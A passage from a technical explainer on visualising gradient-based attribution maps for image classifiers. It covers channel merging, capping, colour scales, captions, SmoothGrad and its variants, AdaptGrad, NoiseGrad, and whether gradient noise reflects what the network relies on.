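| Sum of absolute values | 6 | 3 |

The mean leaves P blank, while every other rule ranks P above Q. A mean or plain sum of gradients measures how the class score changes when all three channels rise together. For P these effects cancel, although making P redder would still raise the score. For contribution scores, the plain sum has an advantage because the pixel scores still add up to the difference in class score from the baseline.

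The score also depends on whether the absolute value is taken before or after the channels are added, and a heatmap labelled "absolute values" could use either order. Captum, Meta's open-source attribution library, adds the channels first and by default takes the absolute value afterwards, which gives P a score of 0. The SmoothGrad recipe takes the absolute values first and then adds them, which gives P a score of 6.

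The literature has no agreed rule for combining a pixel's channel scores into one number, so *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) tried ten. It tested heatmaps on a network that answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" about computer-generated scenes, where the relevant object is known. Squared norms did best on the share of the total score that fell inside the object, while the largest absolute value did best on a measure that depended only on the ranking of the pixels. Squaring alone can raise the first measure. If one pixel inside the object scores 3 and three pixels outside score 1 each, half of the total lies inside. After squaring, the share is 9 out of 12, or three quarters, although the ranking hasn't changed.

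### Positive and negative scores

Smilkov and colleagues found that whether the gradient's sign is useful depends on the images. The handwritten digits in MNIST are always white on black, so a positive gradient always means that more white at that spot would favour the class. For ImageNet photographs, absolute values gave clearer maps. They suggest this may be because a dark ball on a bright background produces negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background produces positive ones, although both are equally good evidence for "ball".

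That reasoning applies less well to contribution scores, where a negative value can mean evidence against the class. In *Exploring Principled Visualizations for Deep Network Attributions*, Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues (2019) examined maps made with Integrated Gradients. The negative pixels usually lay right beside positive ones, probably on the other side of the same edge, and showing them only added clutter. Occasionally an entire feature was negative, and an absolute-value map would colour it the same as a feature that supported the class. They recommend showing experts both signs at first, and dropping the negative scores only if they prove redundant.

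Some researchers set negative scores to zero, as Grad-CAM does. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) does this on the grounds that researchers generally consider negative attributions unreliable, and because it worked better than the alternatives tried. But the paper's task was to predict where people look, and a rule that improves those predictions may still discard information the model used.

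### Capping the outliers

In most gradient maps, a few pixels have far larger values than the rest. Smilkov and colleagues warn that the map may end up almost entirely black if the largest value gets the brightest colour. They found that it was enough to cap the scores at the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of the pixels do not exceed.

Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues measured the problem on a photograph of a fireboat. Without a cap, the map showed roughly the 500 highest-scoring pixels, which held only 7.7% of the total attribution. It highlighted the water jets on the left but not the boat or the jets on the right. Covering 75% of the attribution would have required showing pixels with scores as low as one twenty-fifth of the top score. On a brightness scale of 0 to 255, those pixels get a level of about 10, which looks black. Capping scores at the 99th percentile reduced the ratio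 between the top score and theirs from 25 to 5, which raised their brightness to about 50 and made them visible. However, capping also makes the top 1% of pixels look the same.

"Capped at 1%" and "capped at 2%" may refer to different kinds of percentage. In a map of a million pixels, the 99th-percentile rule caps the top 10,000. Captum by default caps the pixels that together hold the top 2% of the total attribution. In the fireboat map that would be at most about 130 pixels, since the top 500 hold 7.7%. Some maps also have a floor. *Negative Flux Aggregation to Estimate Feature Attributions* (2023) raises everything below the 80th percentile to a common lower bound, so four fifths of the picture looks empty whatever the model did.

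Users do not always prefer maps that make more of the attribution visible. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues showed eye doctors two maps for each of 87 retinal photographs, one uncapped and one capped at the 95th percentile with the lowest 30% of scores removed. The doctors preferred the uncapped map about two to one. The uncapped map missed important features more often, but the capped map more often highlighted irrelevant ones. The researchers concluded that their cap was probably too aggressive and suggested giving users a slider. They measured preference, not diagnostic accuracy, and a doctor may prefer a map simply because it leaves out features the doctor would not have looked at.

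### Six scores drawn in three ways

Suppose that six pixels, A to F, have the scores 4, −2, 1, −40, 3 and −1 after the channels have been merged. The table gives the brightness of each pixel, from 0 for blank to 1 for the strongest colour, under three settings. (A percentile means little with six numbers, so the cap is simply 4.)

| Setting | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 4 | −2 | 1 | −40 | 3 | −1 |
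| Absolute values, no cap | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Absolute values, capped at 4 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Positive scores only | 1.00 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |

The first setting produces a single bright dot at D, so a viewer would conclude that the model relied on one pixel. With the cap, four of the six pixels have at least half the full brightness, and A looks as important as D, although D's score is ten times as large. With positive scores only, A is the most prominent pixel and D is not visible.

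### What rescaling each image hides

All three settings divide the scores by the largest value left after any capping, so a map of tiny scores looks as strong as a map of large ones. If another photograph's scores were each a thousandth of these, and the cap shrank in proportion, as a percentile cap would, its three pictures would be identical to these.

Rescaling scores can be useful. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods, takes absolute values and then maps the smallest score in each heatmap to 0 and the largest to 1, to compare where the methods put their scores rather than how large the scores are. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) divides each map by its total, which turns the scores into shares. But comparing the brightness of two rescaled maps can be misleading because, according to the textbook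 *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), the rescaled values have only a relative meaning.

Sundararajan and Taly (2018) drew Integrated Gradients maps for handwritten digits while replacing a network's trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. As the network's score for the original label dropped, the sum of the attributions fell towards zero. But the values in each drawing still ran from 0 to 255, so the pictures did not show this decrease.

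Tětková and colleagues solve the problem by dividing all the maps in a set by the same number, preferably the 99th percentile of the whole set, so that a single outlier doesn't determine the scale. *Feature Accentuation* (2024) also takes its upper and lower limits from all the maps together. A shared scale only makes sense within one method, because different methods produce numbers of very different sizes. A colour bar marked with the original scores would also help. Captum omits the colour bar by default, and when a user switches it on, the bar shows the rescaled values. Captum does issue a warning when it is about to divide by a number close to zero.

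### One-sided and two-sided colour scales

A one-sided scale, such as white to red, suits scores that are never negative. Signed scores need a two-sided scale, such as blue through white to red, with the neutral colour at zero. To centre the scale on zero, a program has to extend it equally far in both directions, up to the largest absolute value.

If the scale runs from the smallest score to the largest instead, the neutral colour moves away from zero. *Visualizing Results*, a guide to another attribution library, Zennit, demonstrates this with a ripple pattern whose values range from −0.5 to 1. Zero then lies a third of the way along the scale and appears bluish, so the pattern looks mostly negative. With the six scores above, the scale would run from −40 to 4, and white would represent −18. Pixels B and F would appear strong red, as if they were positive.

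The colours follow no convention. Red marks negative scores in Captum's two-sided scale and positive scores in Zennit's default scale. Smilkov and colleagues used blue, grey and red to compare the maps for two classes in photographs containing two objects, such as a cat and a dog. They rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and subtracted one from the other. Grey means that a pixel has the same rescaled score for both classes, whether high or low.

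### Multiplying by the image

Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values estimates how much each pixel contributes, but Smilkov and colleagues warn that it can also create sharp edges that are not in the gradients. Suppose four neighbouring pixels all have a gradient of 2, and their values are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The products are 0, 0, 2 and 2, so the map has a sharp edge in the middle even though the gradient is the same for all four pixels.

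Multiplying by the input can make noise look like an explanation. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that the gradient map of a linear model with random weights is white noise, while Integrated Gradients, which includes this multiplication, returns a noisy version of the photograph. They found that the input dominates the product especially in pictures that are mostly zeros, such as white digits on black.

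Pixels with the value zero disappear from such a map, like the black ball on a white background, but how the programmer encoded the image determines which pixels are zero. The scenes in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* have a grey background, and the network received pixel values between 0 and 1. If the researchers had shifted the values to an average of zero, the background would have been close to zero and nearly disappeared from the map. They expected that this would have improved the method's results, but the improvement would have come from the encoding and not from a better explanation of what the network does.

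### Enlarging, smoothing and overlaying

Programs usually enlarge a coarse Grad-CAM map by bilinear interpolation, which fills the pixels between cell centres with intermediate values. If neighbouring cells have scores of 2 and 0, the pixel halfway between them gets 1, although Grad-CAM never computed a score for it. This step produces the soft, rounded patches typical of these maps, and their outlines carry no information about the outline of the object.

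Further processing can make patches larger and smoother. *Token-Based Affordance Grounding with Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses attention maps to find the functional parts of objects. It divides each enlarged map by its maximum, raises the values to the power 0.75, blurs the result and rescales it. The power raises a value of 0.10 to 0.18 and leaves 1 unchanged, so weak regions become stronger relative to strong ones. This makes sense for covering a whole functional part, but in an explanation it would overstate how widely the model's attention was spread. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) blurs maps of brain scans over a few millimetres and then keeps only the highest scores. Unlike SmoothGrad, blurring averages neighbouring scores within one finished map.

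The last step is to lay the map over the photograph. Captum's overlay turns the photograph grey, so that its colours can't be confused with the map's, and draws the map on top at half opacity. Another Captum display mode multiplies the photograph by the rescaled map, so a dark pixel with a high score looks much the same as a bright pixel with a low one.

An overlay also obscures the photograph a doctor may want to inspect. Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues therefore drew only the outlines of the highest-scoring regions, after filling small holes and deleting specks. In a second comparison, on 51 retinal images, doctors preferred the outlines to the capped map by about two to one, even though the outlines missed features more often. The clean-up had probably deleted some small features, and a small dark speck in a retina can be a haemorrhage.

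### What a caption should state

Sarpong and Commey include display choices in their checklist for reporting attributions, and Sundararajan, Xu and colleagues want every map labelled with the class and the model's score for it. Together with the problems above, this suggests that a caption should state:

- the method, the output it explains (which class, and whether the logit or the probability) and the value of that output;
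- the baseline, if the method uses one, and whether the scores include multiplication by the input;
- how the channels were merged, and whether this came before or after any absolute value;
- what happened to negative scores, and what each colour means;
- any cap, floor, blurring or threshold;
- whether the scale belongs to this image alone or to a set, and which original scores correspond to its ends;
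- the size of the map before enlargement.

A caption for a gradient map could read: "This map shows the input gradient of the logit for 'gazelle' (value 14.2). It uses absolute values, summed over colour channels and capped at the 99th percentile of this image. Black is 0, and white is 0.03 or more. The map has not been enlarged or smoothed."

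## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies

Caps and colour scales can make a gradient map easier to read, but they can't remove the cause of its grain, which is in the scores. Two neighbouring pixels in the same patch of fur can have very different gradients. SmoothGrad replaces these scores with averages, in four steps:

1. Make $n$ copies of the photograph.
2. Add a separate random number to every pixel channel of every copy, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
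3. Compute the input gradient of the class score for each noisy copy.
4. Average the $n$ gradients, entry by entry.

If $M_c(x)$ is the gradient map for class $c$ and photograph $x$, the result is

$$\hat M_c(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_k), \qquad \varepsilon_k \sim \mathcal N(0, \sigma^2 I).$$

Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level σ as a fraction of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values, and recommend 10 to 20%. In an 8-bit photograph that uses the full range, that is about 26 to 51 brightness levels, enough to make the copies look very grainy. They chose these figures by eye and found that the best noise level differs from one photograph to another. They also saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies, which take 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient map.

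The same averaging works with other gradient-based methods. Smilkov and colleagues found that it also made maps from Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation more coherent. Researchers still use it, and not only to explain image classifiers. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies it to maps showing which pixels in a training picture influenced a later prediction, and *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad* (2026) includes it among the methods for explaining weather forecasts.

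### The evidence from 2017

Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the grain in saliency maps comes from sharp fluctuations in the gradient. A ReLU network consists of many linear pieces, and its gradient can jump wherever two pieces meet. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the slopes of neighbouring pieces similar.

To look for such fluctuations, they added one sample of random noise to a photograph, with a standard deviation of 0.01, too little for a person to see. They then moved in a straight line from the original image to the noisy one and recorded how the class score's derivatives with respect to one pixel's red, green and blue values changed. The network classified every image on the line correctly, but the derivatives fluctuated widely, even compared with the largest entry in the whole gradient.

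This is good evidence that a raw gradient can depend on trivial details of the input. But it comes from one pixel on one short path, and the noise was far weaker than SmoothGrad's. Fluctuations between indistinguishable images would justify averaging over a tiny neighbourhood, but they do not explain why the best-looking maps need copies that are visibly different from the original.

The researchers made maps for Inception v3, a network trained on ImageNet photographs, and for a small network for handwritten digits. In a random sample of 200 photographs, they judged SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than those of the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients. A coherent map was one whose highlights lay on the object and not on the background. The improvement was greatest for objects on a uniform background. Guided Backpropagation produced the sharpest maps but often failed on images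 with uniform backgrounds. In photographs with two objects, SmoothGrad also seemed best at giving the two classes different maps.

The SmoothGrad paper includes no quantitative test, on the grounds that nobody knows the correct map for a photograph. Its comparison therefore concerns how plausible the maps look to people, not how faithful they are to the model.

Smilkov and colleagues also tried adding noise to the training images, an old technique for making networks less sensitive to details of their training data. This made the maps cleaner for both networks, and combining it with SmoothGrad gave the cleanest maps. Training with noise produces a different network, whose gradients may themselves be smoother, while SmoothGrad leaves the network unchanged and changes what the map shows.

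### The gradient of a blurred model

What SmoothGrad measures has an exact description. Let the *blurred model* be the model's average output over all noisy copies of an input:

$$f_\sigma(x) = \mathbb E\,[f(x+\varepsilon)] = \int f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon,$$

where $p$ is the density of the noise. Differentiating with respect to $x$ and moving the derivative inside the integral gives

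$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \int \nabla f(x+\varepsilon)\,p(\varepsilon)\,d\varepsilon = \mathbb E\,[\nabla f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

SmoothGrad approaches the right-hand side as the number of copies grows, so its expected map is the ordinary gradient map of the blurred model. *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution* (Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues, 2020) states this result in its first proposition. The blurred model averages the class score over nearby photographs; the photograph itself is not blurred.

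Moving the derivative inside the integral requires that $f$ has no jumps, which holds for networks built from weighted sums and ReLUs. A function that jumps from 0 to 1 has a gradient of zero everywhere except at the jump, so averaging its gradients gives zero, even though its blurred version slopes upwards.

Another form of the result needs no gradients. Substitute $z = x + \varepsilon$, so that $x$ appears only in the density:

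$$f_\sigma(x) = \int f(z)\,p(z-x)\,dz.$$

For a normal density, the derivative of $p(z-x)$ with respect to $x$ is $p(z-x)\,(z-x)/\sigma^2$, and therefore

$$\nabla f_\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,[\varepsilon\, f(x+\varepsilon)].$$

The formula multiplies each copy's noise by the model's output for that copy, averages the results, and divides by σ². A pixel gets a high score if the output tends to be high when the noise makes that pixel brighter. The formula works even for a model whose internal calculations are hidden, and it also gives the correct slope for a function with jumps. But it works poorly for mapping a photograph, because each run yields only one output value for all 150,528 inputs, while each backward pass yields a gradient entry for every input.

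SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed model only if it averages signed gradients, as Smilkov and colleagues' formula does. Sarpong and Commey describe it as such an estimate but write it as an average of absolute values. These can't both be right, because positive and negative gradients cancel in a smoothed model but not in an average of absolute values.

### A straight line with a ripple

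A function of one input shows how the blur removes fluctuations:

$$f(x) = x + 0.1\sin(50x).$$

Its graph is a straight line with a shallow ripple that repeats every 0.126 and never moves the output more than 0.1 from the line. The gradient is $1 + 5\cos(50x)$, which falls from its maximum of 6 at $x = 0$ to its minimum of −4 at $x = 0.063$, although the function lies on the straight line at both points. A raw gradient map would change from strongly positive to strongly negative between two nearly identical inputs.

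Averaging $\cos(50(x+\varepsilon))$ over normal noise gives $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}\cos(50x)$, so the gradient of the blurred model is

$$1 + 5\,e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}\cos(50x).$$

With σ = 0.02, the exponential factor is 0.61 and the swing shrinks from 5 to about 3.0, so the gradient still runs from −2 to 4. With σ = 0.1, the factor is 0.000004, so the ripple practically vanishes and the gradient is about 1 everywhere. If $x$ ranges from 0 to 1, these settings correspond to 2% and 10% noise. The blur nearly removes fluctuations that are short compared with the noise and keeps slow trends.

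These figures assume infinitely many copies. At σ = 0.1, the gradients of individual copies have a standard deviation of about 3.5, so the average of 50 has a standard error of $3.5/\sqrt{50} = 0.5$. A typical result is then 1 ± 0.5, and reducing the error to 0.1 would take about 1,250 copies. In a heatmap of a photograph, such errors can look like the grain that SmoothGrad is supposed to remove.

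Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, come to the surprising conclusion that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand the average as a Taylor series. For one input with gradient $g(x)$, it begins

$$g(x) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,g''(x) + \frac{\sigma^4}{8}\,g''''(x) + \dots$$

They find the raw gradient and higher derivatives in this series, but no term that represents smoothing. The series, however, is the Gaussian blur written out term by term. For the ripple, where $g(x) = 5\cos(50x)$, it becomes

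$$5\cos(50x)\left(1 - \frac{(50\sigma)^2}{2} + \frac{(50\sigma)^4}{8} - \dots\right),$$

and the bracket adds up to $e^{-(50\sigma)^2/2}$, the factor that shrinks the ripple. The smoothing is in the sum and not in any single term. At σ = 0.1 the bracket begins 1 − 12.5 + 78.1, so the first few terms give no hint that the total is almost zero.

### How far the noise reaches

A SmoothGrad map is an accurate map of the blurred model, apart from sampling error. It describes the original model only to the extent that the two models are similar, and at the recommended settings they can differ a great deal. Bykov, Hedström and colleagues (2021) found in *NoiseGrad* that noise of 10 to 20% lowers classification accuracy significantly, because many noisy copies cross the *decision boundary*, where the network's answer changes from one class to another. They suggest that SmoothGrad not only smooths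 out small fluctuations but also collects large gradients near the boundary, where the class probability changes fastest.

Averaging over noisy copies can pick up gradients that are missing at the original input. In the function $\min(1, x_1 + x_2)$, either of two patches is enough evidence for "dog". At (0.6, 0.6) the output is already at its maximum of 1, so the raw gradient is (0, 0). If Gaussian noise with standard deviation 0.2 is added to each input, about 24% of the copies have a sum below 1, where the gradient is (1, 1). SmoothGrad therefore gives each input a score of about 0.24. At (1, 1), only about one copy in 5,000 has a sum below 1, so both scores are practically zero.

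SmoothGrad can produce a nonzero score where the raw gradient is zero, but only if some of the noisy copies land where the output changes. It does not solve saturation in general. Its scores still measure sensitivity, over a neighbourhood instead of at a point, and they do not add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for a baseline.

Bykov and colleagues' explanation is a hypothesis. Smilkov and colleagues mention another possibility, that random noise affects some textures more than others. Either would help explain why SmoothGrad needs visible noise. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* still describes it as uncertain whether the grain encodes something the network has learned.

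### SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad

Two variants use the same noisy copies but combine the gradients differently. *SmoothGrad-Squared* squares each gradient entry before averaging:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} M_c(x+\varepsilon_k)^2.$$

*VarGrad*, which Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, introduced, takes the variance of each entry:

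$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} \big(M_c(x+\varepsilon_k) - \hat M_c(x)\big)^2.$$

A mean of squares equals the square of the mean plus the variance, so SmoothGrad-Squared is the square of the SmoothGrad score plus the VarGrad score. For the rippled line at σ = 0.1, the mean gradient is 1, the variance tends to 12.5 and the mean square to 13.5. The ripple cancels out of the mean gradient but accounts for almost all of the variance and the mean square.

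This can reverse a ranking. Add a second input with a constant slope of 3:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 0.1\sin(50x_1) + 3x_2.$$

With noise of 0.1 on both inputs and many copies, the scores are:

| Score | Input 1 (rippled) | Input 2 (straight) |
|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 1 | 3 |
| Mean absolute gradient | 3.2 | 3 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 13.5 | 9 |
| VarGrad | 12.5 | 0 |

Over distances much longer than the ripple, input 2 changes the output three times as much as input 1, and only plain SmoothGrad shows this. VarGrad gives input 2 a score of zero, and would do so even if its slope were 300. Seo and colleagues correctly note that VarGrad depends only on how much the gradient varies around the input, not on its size there. It measures how unstable a pixel's influence is, a fourth meaning of importance besides sensitivity, contribution and removal effect.

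The variants did far better than the plain mean in the retraining experiments of *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018), even though they keep the fluctuation that SmoothGrad was designed to remove. Hooker and colleagues also point out that nobody had published SmoothGrad-Squared as a method, although it was the default in the open-source SmoothGrad code. A map labelled "SmoothGrad" may therefore show either the plain mean or SmoothGrad-Squared.

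### A linear model fitted to the noisy copies

The formula that uses only function values connects SmoothGrad with LIME. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues, 2021) defines *C-LIME*, a version of LIME for continuous inputs. C-LIME makes copies of the input with Gaussian noise added, runs the model on them, and fits a linear model with a constant term to the outputs by ordinary least squares. All copies have equal weight, and there is no penalty for using many inputs.

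With one input, the slope of a least-squares line is the covariance of input and output divided by the variance of the input, which here is σ². The noise ε has mean zero, so the covariance is $\mathbb E[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)]$. The slope is therefore

$$\frac{1}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,[\varepsilon f(x+\varepsilon)],$$

which is the SmoothGrad score. With several inputs the same calculation works for each one separately, because the noise on one input is independent of the noise on the others. C-LIME and SmoothGrad thus approach the same scores as the number of copies grows. For the rippled line, the common result at σ = 0.1 is 1, the slope of the best straight line through a stretch containing several ripples.

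SmoothGrad therefore also equals the weights of the linear model that best approximates the network over noisy copies of the input. The noise level sets the size of the region the linear model has to fit. *GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) places both methods in a larger family, in which the raw gradient is the limit of SmoothGrad as the noise goes to zero.

The equivalence does not cover the usual form of LIME for photographs, which replaces whole super-pixels with a baseline. It also does not make C-LIME and SmoothGrad interchangeable in practice. Agarwal and colleagues compared them on three small tasks with 2, 11 and 15 inputs and found close agreement with only 100 copies. A photograph has 150,528 inputs, and 100 outputs are too few for a least-squares fit to determine that many weights. In their theory, the number of copies needed grows roughly in proportion to the number of inputs for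 C-LIME, but only with the logarithm of that number for SmoothGrad.

### How stable the maps are

A map is *stable* if similar inputs get similar scores. The usual measure is a constant $L$ such that moving the input by a distance $d$ changes the map by at most $L \times d$. The raw gradient of a ReLU network generally has no such constant, because it jumps where two linear pieces meet. The blurred model's gradient has no jumps, so SmoothGrad's expected map has one.

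Agarwal and colleagues state that if the gradient is never longer than $G$, then $L = G/(2\sigma)$ will do. This constant is too small, as the function $f(x) = |x|$ shows. Its gradient is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right, so $G = 1$. The expected SmoothGrad score is the probability that a noisy copy lands on the right minus the probability that it lands on the left:

$$2\,\Phi(x/\sigma) - 1,$$

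where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The slope of this score at zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}/\sigma$, or about 0.80/σ, which exceeds the published limit of 0.5/σ.

The error lies in a step of the proof that uses the *total variation distance* between two probability densities. The proof equates this distance with the integral of the absolute difference between the densities, but in the inequality that follows, the distance is only half of that integral. Restoring the missing factor of 2 gives $L = G/\sigma$. The smallest constant that works for every function is $\sqrt{2/\pi}\,G/\sigma$. To see this, apply the function-value formula to the gradient in place of $f$. For a step in any direction $u$ of length 1, the map changes at a rate of at most

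$$\frac{G}{\sigma^2}\,\mathbb E\,|u\cdot\varepsilon| = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{G}{\sigma},$$

and $|x|$ reaches this limit.

The correction changes the number, but doubling the noise still halves the limit, and the limit does not depend on how many pixels the photograph has. Wang and colleagues prove a different limit, $2F/\sigma^2$, which requires only that the model's output stays between $-F$ and $F$. Both results describe an average over infinitely many copies. With 50 copies, fresh noise changes the map a little even if the photograph stays the same.

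Wang and colleagues also tested stability against attacks, in which someone alters an image slightly so that the heatmap changes but the predicted class stays the same. On small images, flower pictures and ImageNet photographs, SmoothGrad was more robust to these attacks than the raw gradient and Integrated Gradients on most measures. Averaging with uniform noise instead of normal noise also helped.

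Stability is useful, but it doesn't show that a map is faithful to the network, since a method that produced the same map for every photograph would be perfectly stable. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* (2024) describes a trade-off. Smoothing makes maps less dependent on the randomness of training, so two networks trained in the same way get more similar maps, but it can also move each map further from its network's gradient.

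### AdaptGrad: keeping the noise within the pixel range

Noise can push pixels beyond the darkest or brightest possible value, into a range the network was not trained on. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, measured how often this happens in 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using 20% noise and 50 copies of each. Every photograph was affected, and 12.62% of all noisy pixel values fell outside the valid range.

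Their method, which they published at the NeurIPS conference as *AdaptGrad* (2025), gives each pixel value its own noise level. The level depends on the distance to the nearer end of the range:

$$\sigma_i = \frac{\min(x_i - x_{\min},\; x_{\max} - x_i)}{\sqrt 2\,\operatorname{erfinv}\!\big(\tfrac{1+c}{2}\big)},$$

where erfinv is the inverse of the error function, and $c$ is a confidence level that the researchers set to 0.95. The denominator is then about 2.24. On a scale from 0 to 1, a mid-grey value of 0.5 gets noise of 0.22, a dark value of 0.1 gets 0.045, and pure black and pure white get none. No more than 2.5% of the noisy values fall outside the range.

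For pure black and white pixels, AdaptGrad may create a worse problem than the one it fixes, because it adds no noise to them. If the rippled line describes how the score depends on a black pixel, so that $x = 0$, AdaptGrad returns the raw gradient of 6. In a picture of a white digit on black, most pixels would receive no noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their method may keep more of the original gradient noise, because the nearer end of the range limits the added noise in both directions. The noise levels also depend on the photograph, so each map describes a differently blurred version of the model, which makes maps of different photographs harder to compare.

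The evidence that AdaptGrad gives better explanations is thin. Its maps show more detail, such as the facial features of a fox, and concentrate on fewer pixels. Maps for the network VGG16 scored 0.561 for concentration with AdaptGrad, 0.542 with the raw gradient and 0.533 with SmoothGrad. A concentrated map is easier to read but not necessarily more accurate, since the network may use many pixels. Zhou and colleagues themselves describe such measures as only indirect evidence about an explanation method.

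A photograph with strong noise looks unlike ordinary photographs even if every pixel value is within the valid range, so the network may not process the noisy copies as it would process real pictures.

### NoiseGrad: noise in the weights

Bykov and colleagues' own method, *NoiseGrad*, alters the network instead of the photograph. It multiplies every weight by a random number close to 1, computes a map with the altered network, and averages the maps from many such networks. They recommend increasing the noise until the network's accuracy has lost about 5% of its advantage over guessing. *FusionGrad* adds noise to both the weights and the photograph, at about half the usual strength each. Ten altered networks and ten noisy copies of the photograph were enough in their experiments, but that still requires 100 gradient computations.

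They tested the methods with handwritten digits on unrelated photographic backgrounds, where the background could not help the network to recognise the digit. One measure recorded how well the highest scores matched the location of the digit. The other was a faithfulness measure based on the correlation between the scores of groups of pixels and the change in output after removing them. These are the averages for 256 test pictures:

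| Method | Location | Faithfulness correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 |

SmoothGrad put the highlights on the digit much more often than the raw gradient did, but its faithfulness correlation, which measures how well the scores predict the network's behaviour, was almost the same. The weight-noise methods improved this correlation slightly more, but the differences were still small compared with the variation between pictures (a standard deviation of about 0.15).

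It is also unclear which model a NoiseGrad map explains, because the method averages over altered networks that nobody trained or intends to use. Bykov and colleagues found that NoiseGrad highlighted a dog's nose and eyes where SmoothGrad did not, and they count these features as additional evidence for the class. They may be right, but some of the altered networks could rely on the nose and eyes more than the original does. Testing this would require changing those features in the photograph and running the original network again.

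## Whether gradient noise is an error or part of the model

The case for smoothing a gradient map comes down to three premises and a conclusion:

1. The grain in a raw gradient map looks random.
2. The network does not rely on the grainy pixels.
3. Averaging over noisy copies removes only what the network does not rely on.
4. Therefore a smoothed map shows the network's decision more faithfully.

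If the network does not respond to the pixels that look noisy in a saliency map, the noise is an error and smoothing corrects it. But if the network does respond to them, a faithful map should include the noise.

### How random the grain is

Computing a gradient is deterministic, so the same network and photograph always produce the same map, including its grain. Randomness enters during training, because a network starts from random weights. Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand (2023), in *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps*, found that the gradients of image classifiers vary considerably with these starting weights. They also showed that averaging over many networks can remove the noisy artefacts. SmoothGrad, which averages over noisy copies of the photograph, is not a full substitute because it can still highlight qualitatively different features in networks that differ only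 through randomness in training.

Whether this variation counts as noise depends on the purpose of the map. A biologist who wants to learn what distinguishes gazelles from other animals has no use for details that change from one network to the next, but an engineer who wants to know why one network misclassified a photograph needs those details, because they may be the cause. *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* draws the same distinction between discovering facts about the world and debugging a classifier. The variation may well be left over from random training, but it reflects the weights the network uses to compute its answers.

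### Whether the network relies on the grainy pixels

Smilkov and colleagues raised the possibility that the noise accurately reflects what the network uses, and that the scattered pixels are central to its decision. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) set out to refute this in *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* They trained a network on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing the upper left corner of every training image with a 10-by-10 patch of random values. The network was about as accurate as one trained on the original images. The patch had nothing to do with the class, but the gradient maps were consistently nonzero there.

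The experiment shows that the patch was useless for the task, but not that the network ignored it. A convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere in the image, so a filter that detects edges in the middle also responds in the corner. In their numerical comparison of methods, Kim and colleagues used the same patch in every image, so those pixels never varied during training and the network couldn't learn that changes there don't matter. The nonzero gradient may correctly describe how the network responds to the patch, even though that response doesn't help with the task.

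Their other experiment comes closer to testing what the network relies on. For 100 correctly classified images, they switched off activations in the network's inner layers, either on the object or on the background. The correct class's lead over the highest-scoring other class shrank more when they switched off activations on the object. The network therefore relied more on the object than on the background, where much of the grain lies, but it may still have used the background somewhat.

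Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a dataset in which they knew which half of each image was irrelevant. Each image stacks two blocks in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class, and the other contains a square pattern that is the same for both classes. The trained networks were right 99.99% of the time, and blanking out the square changed almost none of their answers. But the raw gradient maps of ordinary networks highlighted the square as well as the digit.

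When the researchers put the digit at the top of every image, the maps highlighted only the digit. They use the term *feature leakage* for cases where the map for one image also highlights places where the digit appears in other images. For an idealised network with one extremely wide hidden layer, they proved that the gradient can be equally large in every block that ever contains the signal and zero in blocks that never do. Leaked gradient is therefore systematic, and in the idealised case averaging doesn't cancel it because it has the same size for every image.

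Results from ordinary photographs also count against reading a large gradient as a sign of reliance. Shah and colleagues retrained networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. For standard ResNets, a common family of deep networks, on CIFAR-10 and a ten-class version of ImageNet, the pixels with the smallest gradients gave better accuracy whenever less than 40% of the pixels remained. (This measures what a new network can learn from the pixels, so it is indirect evidence about the old one.)

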